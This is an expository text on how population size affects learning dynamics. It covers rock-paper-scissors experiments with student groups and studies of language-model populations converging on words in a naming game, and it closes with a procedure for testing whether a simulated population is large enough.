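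In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested learning models on groups of eight students who played three versions of rock–paper–scissors. All three have the same Nash equilibrium, in which half the group plays scissors, a quarter plays rock and a quarter plays paper. In the stable game, a win pays much more than a tie, and learning models predict that play will spiral in to the equilibrium. In the two unstable games, a tie pays almost as much as a win, and the models predict that play will keep cycling. One of the unstable games reverses which strategy beats which, so its cycle should run in the opposite direction.

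Cason and colleagues reduced sampling noise by having each student play against the average of the other seven instead of one random partner. In one of the unstable games, rock earns 60, 0 or 66, depending on the partner's strategy. At equilibrium it earns 48 on average, but with a single random partner the payoff would have a standard deviation of 28. Matching against the whole group removes this noise completely, so we can't infer from the results how eight people would learn from separate meetings.

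The students played in three-minute periods, while a screen showed what every mixed strategy would earn against the group's current play. Cason and colleagues varied how the students could change strategy and counted how often the group's average play crossed a line drawn from the equilibrium to the edge of the state space. The table gives a rotation index for two of the games. The index is 1 if every crossing went in the predicted direction and 0 if equal numbers went in each direction. The values include corrections by Wang, Zhu and Xu, who found two errors in the counting method (*A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, 2013).

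| How students changed strategy | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, with their mix moving gradually | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| At any time, with immediate effect | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Every nine seconds, to any mix | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Every nine seconds, to a single strategy | 0.13 | 0.79 |

Cycles in the reversed game ran the other way, as predicted. Cycles were larger in the unstable games than in the stable one. They were smaller than exact best replies would produce, which fits a noisy response. In four of the five unstable treatments, average play was closer to the average over the predicted best-reply cycle than to the Nash equilibrium.

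The equation failed in one respect, as cycles in the stable game shrank but did not die out. Cason and colleagues suggest that the students changed strategy in steps too large for a differential equation to describe, though they arrived at this explanation after collecting the data. In a group of eight, chance could also keep such cycles going.

The cycles were cleanest when students adjusted gradually. A student's mix took ten seconds to move from one pure strategy to another, so one student could change the group's average by at most 1.25 percentage points per second. In the last row of the table, one student's switch changed the average by 12.5 points at once. Cason and colleagues credit a referee with observing that slow adjustment gives eight people the inertia of a large population.

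In later periods of the stable game, continuous revision helped keep the group's average play about 0.1 from the equilibrium, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares. As a rough comparison, if eight people independently picked single strategies with the equilibrium probabilities, the distance would typically be 0.28. It would take about 60 such people to bring it down to 0.1.

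Only two values in the table, 0.38 and 0.13, do not differ significantly from zero, and both are for the stable game played in rounds. Wang, Zhu and Xu argue that these groups also cycled, but around their actual average play instead of the Nash equilibrium. Moving the line accordingly raises the indices to 0.41 and 0.14, both significant at the 5% level. This evidence is weak because each treatment had only six groups and the position of the new line depends on the same data used in the test. The groups completed about five net cycles in 15 minutes of play, compared with 43 under gradual adjustment.

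### Groups of six in random pairs

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, kept the randomness that comes from meeting one partner at a time. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, the students in a group formed new random pairs and saw only the result of their own match. The experiment used five versions of the game, which differed in the payoff for a win.

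The groups cycled on average in every version, but slowly, completing one cycle every 32 to 56 rounds (0.018 to 0.031 cycles per round). The speed did not differ significantly between versions with a stable equilibrium and versions with an unstable one. Of the 59 groups that remained after Wang and colleagues excluded one that rarely changed strategy, 11 cycled in the opposite direction on balance. A single group of six, even after 300 rounds, is therefore not enough to establish which way such populations cycle.

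These students could not have responded to population shares, because they never saw them. Wang and colleagues explain the cycles with a simpler rule, in which a player's chance of repeating or changing a strategy depends only on whether the player has just won, lost or tied. For example, players tended to repeat a winning strategy. With response probabilities measured from the same games, the rule predicts average speeds of 0.017 to 0.035 cycles per round, close to those observed. A population can therefore cycle in the direction a learning equation predicts even when its members follow a different rule from the one used to derive the equation.

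### Language models agreeing on a word

Experiments with language models can cover a far wider range of population sizes. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and the prompt does not mention that the agent belongs to a population.

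Most of the experiments used 24 agents and ten names. Populations of all four models tested came to agree on one name, and populations of up to 200 agents did so after a similar number of interactions per agent. Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice.

Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to how agents respond to mixed experience. In a version with two names, M and Q, agents nearly always kept a name that had just matched their partner's and changed one that hadn't, regardless of which name it was. A bias toward M appeared in their third choice. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout the agent's memory, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

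In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) then varied the population size. They used 11 word pairs, chosen for their sensitivity to social bias, and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B. All agents in a population used the same model. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch.

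With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then simulated large populations from this list without calling the model again. In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut against live answers from Phi-4, using a shorter memory. The probabilities differed significantly at the 5% level for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce. The shortcut also closely matched live populations in three test cases, but the largest populations were simulated only with the shortcut.

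The mean-field calculation tracks the share xₖ of agents with each memory k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. This is a mean dynamic in which memories take the place of strategies. A population of 1,000 has fewer agents than there are possible memories, so many of these shares correspond to less than one agent. The equation can still predict the overall share using each word, because errors in many small shares largely cancel.

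### From two agents to ten thousand

In most cases, larger populations favoured one word more strongly, until every simulation ended with that word. The population size needed for this varied greatly. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" always agreed on the same word from N = 2, while Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White" still showed finite-size effects at around 10,000 agents.

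The mean-field equation can be inaccurate even when the outcome is predictable. It assumes that partners' memories are independent, but in a population of two, the agents can only meet each other, so each one's memory is a mirror image of the other's. The equation may correctly predict the final word for two agents but give the wrong path and speed of convergence.

Population size can also change which word wins. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" before any interaction, but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Flint and colleagues explain such changes by how a population reaches agreement:

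- In a small population, a few early choices soon fill everyone's memory. The word that individuals prefer at the start therefore has a good chance of winning.
- In a larger population, early luck averages out, and many agents go through a period of mixed experience. How they respond to that experience then matters more than their first preference.

The preprint's stability calculations fit this account. For Llama, agreement on "straight" is unstable in the mean-field equation, so if a small share of agents used "gay", its use would spread. A small population can still settle on "straight" if chance removes the other word from every agent's memory. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable. Small Llama populations still reached agreement, but large ones often kept using both words.

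GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" show a more gradual change. The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended with "African", the word that large populations favour, and compares it with a simple formula.

| Agents | Simulations | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.0% (fitted) |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The formula comes from comparing random noise with the predicted path's distance from the boundary between the two outcomes. All agents start with empty memories, so the equation predicts one path and one winning word. Chance moves a finite population off that path by a distance proportional to 1/√N, and the other word wins if the population crosses the boundary. If the noise is roughly normal, the predicted word wins with probability Φ(d√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the path's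 distance from the boundary relative to the noise. Fitting the formula to the result for ten agents gives d ≈ 0.184.

The required population is then proportional to 1/d². For the other word to win at most once in 1,000 runs, this model and word pair needs about 280 agents. If d were one sixth as large, it would need about 10,000. No single minimum applies in general, because a modest change in how agents respond to their memories can change d by a factor of several.

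To find d, the modeller has to follow the path from the actual starting state, because checking whether each equilibrium is stable is not enough. In the preprint's calculations, agreement on either word is stable both for Llama with "short" and "tall", where the threshold is 2, and for Qwen with "Black" and "White", where it is about 10,000.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measure a different quantity that also depends on population size. They start with a population that agrees on one word and measure the share of agents that must always use another word before everyone else adopts it. In small populations, this critical share can vary substantially from run to run. As N grows, it rises for some word pairs and falls for others, then settles at the value the mean-field equation predicts. They measured the share in steps of one percentage point, so they could not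 have detected smaller differences from the prediction. In a population of ten, the share can change only in steps of ten points, so a precise threshold is meaningless at that size.

### Testing whether a population is large enough

In a statement from City St George's, University of London, the researchers advise testers to "sweep the range" of group sizes. For a learning model, testing sizes N, 4N and 16N is usually enough to detect a problem.

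1. Start each population from the same distribution of strategies and beliefs, and keep the number of partners m fixed. Measure time in revisions per agent. If every population runs for the same total number of revisions, agents in the largest one will have only a sixteenth of the experience.
2. Run each size about 200 times, record the population shares at several times, and calculate their standard deviation across runs. It should halve from each size to the next. With 200 runs, each estimate is accurate to about 5%. With only 20 runs the figure is 16%, which makes it hard to distinguish halving from a slower decline.
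3. Plot the individual runs to see whether they split between outcomes, which an average can hide.
4. Compare the average across runs with the equation. Away from any boundary between outcomes, the gap should fall to about a quarter each time. If it stops shrinking, adding agents won't help, because the equation itself is wrong for this model.

The next table shows the second and third steps applied to logit agents in the original stag hunt. With β = 1 there is one long-run outcome. With β = 10 and 30% stag hunters at the start, the equation predicts hare hunting, but some runs end in stag hunting. The figures are approximate and use the error formulas for finite populations.

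| Agents | β = 1: standard deviation | β = 10: runs ending in stag | β = 10: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 points | 38% | 49 points |
| 400 | 2.8 points | 27% | 44 points |
| 1,600 | 1.4 points | 11% | 31 points |

The first population passes the test, and 100 agents may be enough if an error of five or six points is acceptable. The second fails at all three sizes and would need nearly 6,000 agents to bring the share of runs ending in stag below 1%. Even if none of 200 runs ends in stag, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

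A spread that stops shrinking suggests correlated choices or a neighbouring population that stayed small. If the spread falls by only about 30% at each step, the model may be close to a change in its number of equilibria. The test covers only the period simulated, so it may miss a rare move to another equilibrium that takes far longer to appear.

The number of partners, m, needs a separate test that holds N fixed at its largest size and sets m to 1, 4 and 16. If average play changes with m, as it did for Q-learners in the stag hunt, the equation needs a term for partner noise, however large the population. Modellers who let every agent meet everyone else can easily miss this, because m is then N − 1 and grows with N.
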